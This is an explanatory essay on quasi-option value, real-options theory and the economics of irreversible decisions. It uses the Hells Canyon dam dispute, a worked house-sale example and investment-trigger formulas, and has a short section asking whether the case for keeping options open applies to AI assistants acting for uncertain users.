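# Quasi-option value and irreversibility: does the economic case for keeping options open apply to AI assistants?

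## What does it mean to keep an option open, and why might it be worth paying for?

Keeping an option open means putting off an irreversible step so that the choice is still there later. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still flood it next year, but it cannot restore the valley after flooding it. Economists have studied the value of this flexibility since the 1960s, first for wild land and later for business investment. Their main finding is that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits can undervalue the more flexible choice if the decision-maker will learn something useful in the meantime. People face similar choices when they consider selling a house, marrying or resigning from a job. Some now hand parts of these choices to AI assistants, software that can book, send, delete or sign on a user's behalf.

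### A dam and a canyon

A dispute over Hells Canyon, the deepest gorge in North America, on the Snake River in the north-western United States, set economists thinking about this question. *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf 2016) tells the history. A power company was already building three dams in the canyon when, in 1957, a consortium of four utilities proposed another further downstream. Two public bodies submitted rival plans for the same stretch of river, and the Federal Power Commission, which licensed dams, chose the consortium. The losing federal department sued, and in 1967 the Supreme Court sent the case back and told the commission, for the first time, to consider whether any dam there served the public interest.

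In the same year John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, published the argument that a society that preserves a landscape can still develop it later, whereas development rules out preservation for good. He later gave evidence to the commission. *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972), which he wrote with two colleagues, compared the conventional estimate of the dam's value, $2.9 million a year, with the value of the fishing and hunting it would destroy, about $0.9 million in the first year. On that comparison, the dam was worth roughly three times as much as the fishing and hunting.

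They still opposed the dam, because of two trends that had nothing to do with new information. A hydroelectric dam is worth what it saves over the next cheapest source of power, and they expected that saving to shrink as other power stations improved. Demand for wild rivers was also growing with population and income. With both trends included, and under mid-range assumptions, preserving the canyon needed to be worth only about $80,000 in the first year to outweigh the benefits of the dam.

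That verdict rests on forecasts, and another analyst could forecast differently. Costello and Kolstad (2015), in *Mining and Quasi-Option Value*, trace part of the later theory to a deeper worry about the same river. In their account, even an analysis that allowed for uncertainty gave the dam positive expected net benefits, and the prospect of losing the river for centuries seemed to make no difference. The analysis appeared to leave out some cost of taking an irreversible step. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out what that cost was.

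### The terms of the calculation

A lottery ticket with an even chance of paying $100 or nothing has an *expected value* of $50, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

*Net present value* is a project's benefits minus its costs, with later sums marked down because money in hand can earn interest. At 10% a year, $110 due next year is worth $100 today, so a project that costs $90 now and returns $110 next year has a net present value of $10. When returns are uncertain, analysts use expected values. The usual rule is to go ahead if the net present value is positive. Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?* that this simple rule compares acting now with never acting. It can give the wrong answer because it leaves out the option of acting later, after learning more.

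Many people would not pay $50 for the ticket. Economists describe such people using *expected utility*. They convert each sum of money into utility, a measure of how much good it does the person, and then take the weighted average of the utilities. If someone's utility is the square root of the amount won, $100 gives 10 units and the ticket gives 5 on average, the same as a guaranteed $25. Someone who would accept a guaranteed sum smaller than the gamble's expected value instead of the gamble is *risk-averse*.

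*Willingness to pay* is the most a person would give up to have something, and *consumer surplus* is that amount minus the price. A hiker who would pay up to $30 for a day in the canyon and spends $10 has a surplus of $20. When entry to a wild place is free, the surplus equals the visitors' full willingness to pay, which Fisher and colleagues used in principle to measure the value of recreation in the canyon.

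The case for keeping options open does not depend on risk aversion. Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, sets out Arrow and Fisher's argument using a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk and considers only the average outcome. Waiting can benefit even this person because it can raise that average.

### Three ingredients

The argument for waiting applies only when a step is irreversible, its consequences are uncertain, and information about them will arrive later. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, quotes Fisher listing the same conditions. An authority that builds the dam now cannot use what it later learns about the canyon. If it waits, it can decide whether to build after learning how much the canyon matters.

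Suppose there were no uncertainty, and the commission knew what the canyon would be worth in every future year. It would learn nothing from later studies, so it could settle the whole timetable today. It might still have reason to delay building, for example if building costs were about to fall.

Suppose instead that the uncertainty were real but permanent. In ten years the commission would face the same odds as now, having gone ten years without the electricity. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, states that there is nothing to gain from delay if it cannot resolve the ignorance. The information must also be able to change the decision, so a survey of the canyon's wildlife is no reason to wait if the commission would build regardless of the results.

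Finally, suppose engineers could remove the dam and restore the river at no cost. The commission could then build the dam, collect the power, and take the dam down if the canyon proved more valuable. Dasgupta shows that the problem then splits into two separate choices, one for each period, and today's choice depends only on today's benefits. Nothing done today restricts the later choice, so it doesn't need protecting.

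Demolishing a real dam would not restore the valley, as Fisher and Krutilla (1983) explain in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*. Sediment settles behind the dam, and waterlogged banks slide into the reservoir when the water level drops, as happened at a reservoir in the upper reaches of Hells Canyon, so whatever grows back afterwards grows on different ground. They also contrast protecting the geysers in Yellowstone National Park, which a legislature can reverse by repealing the law, with tapping them for power, which will in time stop the eruptions permanently.

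Everything is irreversible in a trivial sense, since nobody can get a spent afternoon back. Sunstein raises this objection and suggests treating irreversibility as a scale, measured by the cost of undoing an effect. An *irreversible choice*, then, is one that a person cannot undo later, or can undo only at a cost high enough to matter. The size of the loss matters too. Sunstein observes that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but nobody takes special precautions to prevent it. Permanence also matters little if no one will want to go back. Fisher and Krutilla note that it would pose no special problem if wild land were steadily losing value relative to the goods that industry can extract from it.

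Even when all these conditions hold, immediate development can still be the right decision. Irreversibility adds to the case for waiting, but the benefit of learning may be smaller than the *cost of delay*, which is what is lost by not acting in the first period. Here, that is the electricity the region goes without. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) defend Arrow and Fisher against a critic on this ground in *Quasi-Option Value*.

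### Three ideas called "option value"

Economists have given nearly the same name to three different quantities:

- *Option value* in the sense of Burton Weisbrod, who introduced the term in 1964, is the *option price* (the most a person would pay now, whatever happens later, to guarantee future access to a good) minus the expected consumer surplus; it can be positive or negative.
- *Quasi-option value*, from Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is the expected gain from being able to use later information, given that nobody has yet taken the irreversible step.
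- The *value of waiting*, or Dixit–Pindyck option value, is what the chance to act now or later, with learning, is worth beyond the chance to act now or never.

The last of these belongs to real-options theory, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought to a wide audience in 1994. A *real option* is the right, but not the obligation, to take a practical step, such as making an investment, now or later.

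Weisbrod's quantity differs from the other two because it doesn't require learning. The OECD chapter concludes that the other two are equivalent, though a footnote acknowledges that their definitions differ. Traeger's analysis shows that this difference can matter. For example, a dam might be so profitable that delaying it would be a mistake. Information would still be of some use to an authority that did delay, so the quasi-option value can be positive. But the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero, because the option to wait adds nothing when building now is the best choice.

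### Selling a house

The same reasoning applies to more than landscapes. Sunstein applies it to people who would give up a lot to keep the possibility of having another child, even though they are far from sure they want one. He also applies it to couples, who have more reason to keep their flexibility before marrying if divorce is hard.

A house sale is a plainer case for working through the theory. A woman is deciding whether to sell the house she has lived in for years. Selling now brings her a modest, certain gain in the present period, but how she will fare in the next period is uncertain. She may enjoy the money and the freedom to move, or she may miss the place more than she expected and find that the new owner will not sell it back. The good outcome is somewhat more likely, but the loss from the bad one would be somewhat larger than the gain from the good one. If she keeps the house,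 she forgoes the early gain but can still sell at the start of the next period, perhaps knowing by then which outcome to expect.

She may be unsure about facts, such as whether a job in another city will last, or about herself, such as how much the house matters to her. Either way, her decision resembles the one about the valley in form, since both involve a step that is hard to reverse, an uncertain result and a chance to learn. Whether doubt about one's own values behaves like doubt about the world is a separate question.

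### An assistant acting for someone else

Now suppose the woman has an AI assistant that handles her correspondence. A buyer has made an offer, she has said she is inclined to accept, and the assistant could send the acceptance tonight. Should it do so, ask her again, or hold the message until morning? The general question is whether the economists' results justify an assistant preserving the options of a user who is unsure what they value.

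The conditions that make it valuable to keep an option open arguably hold for AI assistants. A signed contract, a non-refundable ticket and a deleted folder with no backup are all irreversible in the economic sense. The assistant often has only a rough idea of what its user wants, and the user's own idea may be little better. More information is usually available later, and getting it can take far less effort than studying a canyon's ecology, because the assistant can simply ask. Advice can also have irreversible effects, since a user who acts on a confident recommendation may take a step that no later conversation can undo.

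But the valley had one decision-maker, whereas here the user and the assistant may be unsure of different things. *Self-uncertainty* is a person's uncertainty about what they value now or will value later. The *assistant's uncertainty* is about what the user values, and the user may not share it. If the woman is sure she wants to sell, she learns nothing by waiting a night, and she loses the sale if the buyer withdraws.

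Waiting may also be a poor way for a person to learn. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives whether or not anyone takes the irreversible step from information that only the step can produce. They think the first kind is more common for wild land, where scientists can study the plants without flooding them, and they give exploratory drilling for offshore oil as an example of the second. Personal decisions may be more like drilling. Someone can spend years wondering whether she would be happy in another city and find out within a few months of moving there.

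The two cases also differ in who is entitled to decide. The Federal Power Commission had the job of weighing the canyon's uses on the public's behalf. An assistant's user has usually asked for help with a task, and may prefer a quick, final decision to a better-informed one. Quasi-option value measures what an open option is worth to whoever will make the later choice, but it does not establish whether someone else may keep that option open against the person's instructions.

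## What did Arrow, Fisher and Henry show about irreversible decisions?

Arrow, Fisher and Henry assume that a single authority makes every choice and wants the best average result over time, and they set aside the question of who may decide for whom. They showed that such an authority will take irreversible steps too readily if it plans on today's averages and ignores what it will learn. They also worked out how large a correction it needs. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later reduced the argument to a few lines of algebra.

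### Two periods and one tract of land

An authority controls a tract of wild land over two periods. In the first period, it either develops the whole tract or preserves it. Development is permanent, so the authority can make the same choice again at the start of the second period only if it preserved the land in the first.

The authority knows what each use of the land is worth in the first period, but not what it will be worth in the second. The unknown facts, θ, might include the future price of electricity or the medical uses of a plant that grows only there. B₁(1) and B₁(0) are the first-period benefits of developing and of preserving the land. B₂(1, θ) and B₂(0, θ) are the second-period benefits of having developed land or wild land, given θ. All amounts are present values net of costs, and E[ ] means expected value.

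Developing now is worth

B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

whether or not the authority learns anything later, because it could not act on the news.

The worth of preserving depends on what the authority will know when it chooses again. If it will know no more than it does today, it can only pick the use with the higher average, and preserving is worth

B₁(0) + max(E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)])

If it will have learned θ by then, it can pick the better use whatever the facts turn out to be. Seen from today, preserving is then worth the average of those better results:

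B₁(0) + E[max(B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ))]

The quasi-option value is the worth of preserving with learning minus its worth without learning. B₁(0) appears in both and cancels, which leaves

quasi-option value = E[max(B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ))] − max(E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)])

The two terms contain the same benefits and probabilities. They differ only in whether the authority chooses before or after it knows the facts.

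The model has some strong simplifications: the authority learns everything by the second period, learns the same things whether or not it develops, and cannot develop only part of the tract.

### The house, with numbers

The owner from the previous section faces the same problem. Selling now is worth 2 to her in the first period. In the second period, having sold is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4, while having kept the house is worth 0. The units could be tens of thousands of dollars, or some measure of how well her life goes.

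Selling now yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 on average in the second period, so it is worth 2 + 1.2 = 3.2 in total.

Suppose she keeps the house but will learn nothing before the second period. She will then face the same odds and sell, because 1.2 is better than 0. Keeping the house is therefore worth 1.2, and waiting only loses her the early gain of 2, so she should sell now.

Now suppose she will know by the second period how a sale would turn out. With probability 0.6 the news is good, and she sells and gets 10. Otherwise she stays and gets 0. Keeping is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the quasi-option value is 6 − 1.2 = 4.8. Waiting is then worth 6 − 3.2 = 2.8 more than selling immediately, which equals the quasi-option value minus the cost of delay, 4.8 − 2.

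The 4.8 is also the probability of the bad outcome times the loss it would bring, 0.4 × 12. Fisher and Hanemann derived this formula for the two-outcome case in their 1985 note. It applies whenever the authority would go ahead in the second period based on the averages alone, so that the news helps by stopping it in the bad cases. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, describes the same quantity as the expected loss in situations where the decision-maker would reverse the step if they could.

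The size of the good outcome therefore doesn't affect whether she should wait. If selling turns out well, she gets the 10 whether she sold early or late. By waiting, she gives up the early gain but avoids the bad outcome. She should wait if 12 times the probability of the bad outcome is more than 2, which means a probability above one in six.

The quasi-option value depends on how likely each outcome is. If the two were equally likely, having sold would be worth −1 on average, so an owner who expected no news would plan to stay. With news, she could sell if the outcome was going to be good, and the quasi-option value would be 0.5 × 10 = 5. It peaks at about 5.5, when the probability of the good outcome is about 0.55 and selling and staying are worth the same on average. It falls to zero as either outcome approaches certainty.

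### Why learning cannot lower the value of keeping

An owner who has learned how a sale would turn out can still do what she would have done without knowing. She changes that plan only when she sees a better option, so her result is at least as good in every case, and therefore on average.

Fisher reaches the same conclusion with *Jensen's inequality*, the theorem that the average of a convex function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Taking the larger of two numbers is a convex function. In the house example, the function is the larger of zero and the outcome of selling, so its graph is flat for losses and rises for gains. Its values at +10 and −12 are 10 and 0, and their probability-weighted average is 6. Its value at the average outcome, 1.2, is only 1.2.

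The two sides are equal when the news could not change the choice. If the bad outcome of selling were +1 instead of −12, the owner would sell in the second period whatever she heard. Keeping would be worth 6.4 with or without learning, and the quasi-option value would be zero.

None of this requires risk aversion, since the owner is comparing plain averages, 6 and 3.2. Fisher points out that the benefits can be measured in utility instead, so that the model also covers people who dislike risk. The quasi-option value is at least zero either way.

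### What the papers of 1974 proved

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) compared an authority that takes account of future learning with one that ignores it. The first needs a larger immediate benefit to justify development. Arrow and Fisher described this difference as a reduction in the net benefits of development, and concluded that efficient policy will generally involve some restriction of development. They added that analysts should then balance the reduced benefits against costs in the usual way.

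Henry, working separately, considered a planned ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests (*Investment decisions under uncertainty*, 1974). He proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their expected values will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. He called this the "irreversibility effect". Economists now use the name for the broader claim that expecting better information should move today's choice towards the more reversible option.

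Henry's point is easy to miss because replacing a gamble with its average is often harmless. A person indifferent to risk values a sure 1.2 and a gamble worth 1.2 on average equally, as long as there is nothing more to decide. If the person can see the result and then decline it, the gamble is worth more, because they can avoid the bad outcome. A planner who enters only the average of 1.2 for the second period leaves out the bad outcome and so sees no reason to wait for news about it. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have made this substitution.

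The resulting bias changes the owner's decision only when the early gain is between 0 and 4.8. If she plans on averages, she sells now whenever the early gain is above zero, but if she expects to learn, she should sell now only when it is above 4.8. Between the two thresholds, planning on averages always leads her to sell when she should wait. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, a survey of the theory, concludes that the usual cost-benefit rules are biased in favour of irreversible investments for this reason.

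In his other paper of that year, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974), Henry called the premium on keeping irreplaceable assets "option value", so the terminology remained confusing. Linnemer (2026), in *Man of Merit*, recounts that during the 1970s Henry published theory in leading journals while carrying out detailed case studies of environmental decisions.

Both sets of results assume that the authority develops everything or nothing, or that benefits rise in strict proportion to the area developed, which leads to the same all-or-nothing choice. That suits the sale of a house, but a forest can be partly cleared. Graham-Tomasi proved in 1985, for one model with partial development, that an authority expecting to learn still develops less, provided there is some chance of discovering that it would otherwise have developed too much. Under more general assumptions,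 the irreversibility effect can fail.

### Is it just the value of information?

Decision analysts already had a measure of the value of finding something out. The *expected value of perfect information* is the average result of choosing after learning the truth, minus the average result of the best choice made without knowing it. Conrad (1979), in *Information, Option, and Existence Value*, traced option value to this more basic idea. Conrad (1980), in *Quasi-Option Value and the Expected Value of Information*, treated quasi-option value and the expected value of information as equivalent.

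Conrad was right that learning is the source of the gain, but the value of information and the quasi-option value are not always equal. In the house example, the owner's best choice is to sell now, for 3.2, if she won't learn anything by waiting, and to wait, for 6, if she will. The information is therefore worth 2.8 to her, while the quasi-option value is 4.8.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, explained the gap. Quasi-option value is the value of information on the condition that the authority preserves the land in the first period. For the ordinary value of information, the authority is free to make its best first move in each case. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, showed that quasi-option value is always at least as large as the ordinary value of information.

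We can see when they agree by changing only the early gain from selling. A penalty for repaying the mortgage this year might turn that gain into a loss of 1, or a generous buyer might raise it to 7.

| Early gain from selling | Selling now | Keeping, no learning | Keeping, with learning | Quasi-option value | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 6 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
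| 7 | 8.2 | 1.2 | 6 | 4.8 | 0 |

With the penalty, the owner should keep the house for now even if she expects no news, and the two measures are equal. Conrad's numerical example produced equal values because, as Graham-Tomasi noticed, Conrad had implicitly assumed a case like this, in which preserving is the best first step with or without learning.

With the generous buyer, the owner is like an authority whose dam is too profitable to delay. The information is worth nothing to her, but the quasi-option value is still 4.8, because the buyer's offer doesn't affect how much the news would help if she kept the house.

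The economist Myrick Freeman argued that quasi-option value need not be positive. Fisher and Hanemann replied in 1985 that he had confused it with the net benefit of preserving. If the early gain is 7, for example, the net benefit of keeping the house is 6 − 8.2 = −2.2, but the quasi-option value is still positive.

### Counting it once

Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a *shadow tax*, an imaginary charge on the irreversible step that leads someone who plans using averages to the right decision. If the owner who ignores learning deducts 4.8 from the value of selling now, she gets 3.2 − 4.8 = −1.6, which is 2.8 less than the 1.2 for keeping. An owner who does the full calculation compares 3.2 with 6 and also finds that waiting is better by 2.8.

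But the 6 already includes the value of the news. If she adds the quasi-option value to it, she values keeping the house at 10.8, which is more than she could get from waiting even if everything went well. This double counting can reverse a decision. With the generous buyer, she would turn down an option worth 8.2 for one worth 6.

The OECD chapter warns that quasi-option value does not belong in *total economic value*, though the literature often includes it there. Including it is tempting because that total is a sum of other values that an analyst can estimate separately, such as the value people place on fishing in a canyon and on knowing that it is there. The chapter cites a textbook by Freeman and colleagues, who call quasi-option value a benefit of better decision-making procedures. They argue that someone who already plans for learning has no reason to calculate it, because that person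 already knows the best decision. Fisher and Hanemann agreed with Freeman on this, despite their quarrel with him.

The correction can also be too small. The simple net-present-value rule ignores the option of selling later, which has some value even without any news. Traeger calls this part of the option's value the *simple option value*, and it is 1.2 in the house example. His rule is to act now only if the net present value is greater than the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. Suppose the early gain were 4. The net present value of selling now would be 5.2, so an owner who compared it only with the quasi-option value of 4.8 would sell. But the two option values add up to 6, so she should wait.

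### What official guidance does with it

The OECD chapter gives governments a test with nothing to add. It compares developing now with waiting, which includes the chance to choose the better use later, rather than with preserving the land for good. Since waiting is worth at least as much as permanent preservation, the test is at least as hard for a developer to pass as the conventional one. For the house, the conventional comparison is 3.2 against 0, which favours selling, while the OECD's is 3.2 against 6, which favours waiting.

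The chapter then defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the value of the better of the two permanent commitments. This definition gives 6 − 3.2 = 2.8 for the house, while Arrow and Fisher's gives 4.8. Waiting is the better choice under both definitions, so the difference causes no error as long as the analyst compares complete plans. An error could arise if an analyst took a published "quasi-option value" from one study and used it as a correction in another, since the two authors may have subtracted different things. Fisher also equated quasi-option value with the Dixit–Pindyck value in 1997, before Traeger explained the difference.

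The OECD chapter attaches little importance to the size of quasi-option value. It argues that what matters is whether allowing for delay and learning changes the decision. In 1993 Graham-Tomasi found few attempts to estimate the value, and the OECD guide still describes the examples as limited. One reason is that an analyst has to know what future research might find, how likely each finding is, and what the authority would do in response. An analyst who knows all this can solve the decision directly, so the quasi-option value is then mainly of academic interest.

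In 1989, Fisher and Hanemann worked through an example involving a wild perennial relative of corn that botanists had found in a remote mountain range in the Mexican state of Jalisco. If breeders could cross it with ordinary corn, farmers might no longer have to replant every year, but clearing the land would have destroyed the plant's habitat. Fisher and Hanemann used simplified supply and demand curves for American corn and made up the rest. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving the habitat would bring a benefit, of up to $6.82 billion, and a 90% chance that developing it would bring one, of up to $7 billion.

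On average, the future benefits came to $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation. The quasi-option value was $328 million. An authority that ignored learning would therefore clear the land for any immediate advantage, while one that expected to learn would require an advantage of more than $328 million. The figure depends on invented probabilities, but the example shows that an option can be worth protecting even when the averages favour development by four to one, because in a minority of cases the authority would badly want the habitat back.

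Research on actual forests suggests a more modest effect. In a study of Costa Rica reported in the OECD chapter, Erwin Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty about the forest's value did justify conserving more of it. Other factors mattered considerably more, notably the forest's benefits to the rest of the world and its rising value as forest grows scarcer. The Hells Canyon analysis had depended on similar trends.

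Surveys of the public have produced larger effects. At Clear Lake in Iowa, Jay Corrigan, Catherine Kling and Jinhua Zhao estimated how much less people would pay to commit to cleaner water immediately if they could instead wait a year and learn more. According to the OECD chapter, this "commitment cost" was more than 75% of the average amount people would pay, though only 158 people took part. Residents of a city in Sardinia, told that scientists could still learn more about a nearby wetland, were willing to pay extra for plans that avoided irreversible steps. These surveys suggest that people value the chance to learn, but they measure what people say they would pay, not how much better an authority's decisions would turn out.

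Fisher and Hanemann proposed a survey asking planners to put a value on information about future benefits that would arrive before the next decision, assuming no development now. They conceded that the question is too complicated for the general public. Even a sophisticated planner might give two different answers, one for the most he would pay to get the information and another for the least he would accept to go without it.

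## How does real-options theory decide when to stop waiting?

The owner in the house example learns everything at the start of the second period, so she has one obvious time to reconsider. Most people who put off a decision have no such date, because information about something like a property market or an oilfield arrives gradually. Someone who waits until no doubt remains may wait forever. The stopping rule in real-options theory is to act once the step is worth sufficiently more than it costs. Economists derived this rule by treating the chance to invest as a financial option.

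### An investment as a call option

A *call option* on a share gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy the share at a fixed price. If the share rises above that price, the holder can buy it and gain the difference. Otherwise, the holder can decline to buy and lose only what the option cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that a firm that can delay a project is in the same position. The cost of the project corresponds to the fixed price, and the finished project to the share. Investing uses up the option, because the firm can no longer hold back if conditions get worse.

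Pindyck's example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the income from a factory built today is worth $1,100, so building now has a net present value of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has a net present value of $386.

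Waiting is therefore better by $86, although building now would be profitable on average. Pindyck also counts the lost option as a cost. A firm that builds today spends $800 and gives up an option worth $386, so its full cost is $1,186, more than the $1,100 it gets. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the income lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a bad investment.

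The firm would still do better to wait even if it could insure against a fall in the market by selling future widgets in advance at a fixed price. Pindyck shows that the net present value of building now would still be $300. Insurance spreads the gains and losses differently without raising their average.

### When is the project worth enough?

McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, derived the rule for when to stop waiting and invest in a project whose value keeps fluctuating. Dixit and Pindyck made it a central result of their 1994 textbook.

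A firm can pay a fixed cost I at any time to obtain a project worth V. The firm always knows what V is today, but not what it will be tomorrow. Over a short interval dt, the value changes by

dV = αV dt + σV dz

Here α is the expected growth rate of V, σ is its volatility (roughly, the size of a typical random percentage change over a year), and dz is a random shock that averages zero. This process, called *geometric Brownian motion*, is also a standard model of share prices.

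Suppose the firm plans to invest as soon as V rises to some level C. It will then gain C − I. A dollar promised for that moment is worth less than a dollar today, because the moment may be far off or may never come. McDonald and Siegel used a result from probability theory to show that such a dollar is worth (V/C)^β today, where β is a number greater than 1. The whole plan is therefore worth

(C − I) × (V/C)^β

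A higher C means a larger gain, but a later and less certain one. The value of C that makes the plan worth most is the trigger, V*:

V* = β/(β − 1) × I

Pindyck gives the formula for β:

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}

Here r is the risk-free interest rate, and δ is the yearly return, as a fraction of V, that the firm forgoes by holding the option instead of the project. Pindyck illustrates δ with an apartment building. The owner collects rent, but someone with only an option to buy the building does not, so δ is the yearly rent divided by the building's value. Formally, δ is the total return investors require on the project minus its expected growth rate α.

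In Pindyck's base case, r and δ are both 0.04 and σ is 0.2. Then (r − δ)/σ² is zero and 2r/σ² is 0.08/0.04 = 2, so

β = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 1/2 + 3/2 = 2

and V* = 2/(2 − 1) × I = 2I. The firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs.

If a project costs 1 and is worth 1 today, investing immediately gains nothing. Waiting until the value reaches 1.5 is worth 0.5 × (1/1.5)², or about 0.22. Waiting for 2 is worth 1 × (1/2)² = 0.25, and waiting for 3 is worth 2 × (1/3)², about 0.22 again. The best plan is to wait for 2, which makes the opportunity worth a quarter of the project's cost, even though its net present value under the ordinary rule is zero.

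### What raises and lowers the trigger

The trigger can move a long way when one input changes. The formula gives these results:

| Case | β | Trigger as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base case (r = δ = 0.04, σ = 0.2) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Lower volatility (σ = 0.1) | 3.37 | 1.42 |
| Higher volatility (σ = 0.3) | 1.57 | 2.76 |
| More income lost by waiting (δ = 0.08) | 3.56 | 1.39 |
| Higher interest rate, same δ (r = 0.08) | 1.56 | 2.78 |
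| Higher interest rate, same growth rate (r = δ = 0.08) | 2.56 | 1.64 |

Higher volatility makes the option more valuable, but it also makes the firm less willing to use it. Pindyck offers this as an explanation for what oil companies did in the mid-1980s, when oil prices had fallen and become harder to predict. The companies paid more than ever for the right to drill offshore but spent less on developing the fields.

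A higher δ lowers the trigger because the firm gives up more by waiting. If δ were zero, the firm would lose nothing by holding the option and would never invest, however valuable the project became. If δ were extremely high, the firm would have to invest now or never, and the ordinary net-present-value rule would be correct.

The effect of the interest rate depends on what is held fixed. Pindyck holds δ fixed and finds that a higher rate raises the trigger, because it lowers the present value of a cost the firm will pay later. McDonald and Siegel hold the project's growth rate fixed and find that a higher rate lowers the trigger, because it also makes delay more expensive. They also allow for a chance that the project's value will suddenly drop to zero, which lowers the trigger in the same way.

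These results make "wait until it is worth twice the cost" a poor rule of thumb. The figure of two comes from particular inputs, and a firm needs market data to choose its own. Pindyck's main derivation assumes that investors can buy an asset, or a combination of assets, whose price moves exactly with the project's value. Copper and oil come close to meeting this condition. Where it fails, an analyst can still solve the problem by choosing a discount rate, but Pindyck warns that no theory identifies the correct rate without strong assumptions about the decision-maker's preferences. No market tracks how much a woman will miss her house, so she can rely on the reasoning behind the trigger more than on the number.

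### Why only bad news matters

Ben Bernanke, later the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, had already found a simpler way to express the reason for waiting. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, shows that an investor should commit now only if

cost of delay > probability that news will reveal a mistake × expected size of that mistake

Good news does not appear on the right-hand side because an investor who waits and hears good news can still invest, losing only the cost of delay. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, traces the name "bad news principle" to the version of this work that Bernanke published in 1983.

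The house example follows this rule. The owner should wait because her cost of delay, 2, is below 0.4 × 12 = 4.8. She should wait even if the good outcome is worth 100 instead of 10. Selling immediately would then be worth much more, 2 + 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 12 = 57.2, but waiting would be worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. Waiting is better by 2.8, the same margin as before.

A much less attractive sale could be worth making at once. If the good outcome were +2 and the bad one −1, selling now would be worth 2.8 and waiting only 1.2. Bernanke likewise concludes that it can be right to make an investment with a small positive present value while deferring another whose present value is enormous. The size of the expected gain is therefore a poor guide to how soon to act.

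The principle also explains how uncertainty can stop investment across a whole economy. Bernanke imagines a country that imports energy just after its suppliers have formed a cartel. Firms can build energy-intensive machines, which will do best if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving machines, which will do best if it survives. Either type would earn a positive return, and idle money earns nothing. Even so, firms that are indifferent to risk may wait to build either, because they expect to learn which one they would regret. Once the cartel has lasted long enough to seem permanent, they all invest in energy-saving machines, causing an investment boom.

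Maoz extends the principle to projects whose profits can change in every period. If a firm is choosing between entering a market now and entering when profits next rise, its income after that rise will be the same either way. It therefore needs to compare only the profits it would miss by waiting with the saving from paying the entry cost later. This means that a regulation that reduces profits only above the level at which the firm would enter can lower the project's value without changing when the firm should start it.

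Experimental evidence gives the principle some support. *Investment under Uncertainty* tested it on students and professional traders and describes their choices as broadly consistent with the options model.

But the principle holds only if the cost of delay does not depend on the size of the good outcome. Suppose selling a period late also cost the owner a tenth of what she would gain from a good sale. With a good outcome of 10, the cost of delay would rise from 2 to 2.6, and she should still wait. With a good outcome of 100, it would rise to 8, which is more than 4.8, and she should sell now. The original example leaves out this reason to hurry, which applies to someone who expects a move to improve every year of her life.

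### The dispute over quasi-option value

Real-options theory and the work of Arrow, Fisher and Henry rely on the same insight, but economists disagreed about whether they measure the same quantity. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) distinguished the Arrow–Fisher–Henry value from Bernanke's. Fisher nevertheless argued in 1997, and in a published article in 2000, that quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck value are formally equivalent. He hoped this would let environmental economists borrow from the much larger literature on investment and financial options.

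Fisher's proof mishandles the alternative to acting now. Dixit and Pindyck start from a choice between investing now and never investing. Fisher replaced "never" with "not now, but perhaps later, without any news". He then cancelled the first-period benefits from his two expressions, which assumes that the decision-maker would take the same first step with or without news. But the owner of the house would sell now if she expected to learn nothing, and wait if she expected to learn something.

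*The Dixit–Pindyck and the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry option values are not equivalent* (Mensink and Requate, 2005) corrected the error by showing that the Dixit–Pindyck value is the quasi-option value plus a *pure postponement value*, which is what the decision-maker would gain or lose by delaying without learning anything. Such a delay would reduce the owner's 3.2 to 1.2, so the pure postponement value is −2. Adding this to the quasi-option value of 4.8 gives a Dixit–Pindyck value of 2.8. Fisher conceded the point in 2005, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015).

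In *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) responded to an earlier version of Mensink and Requate's correction. They observed that it covered only the case in which the decision-maker would act immediately if no news were coming. If she would wait anyway, the two values can be equal.

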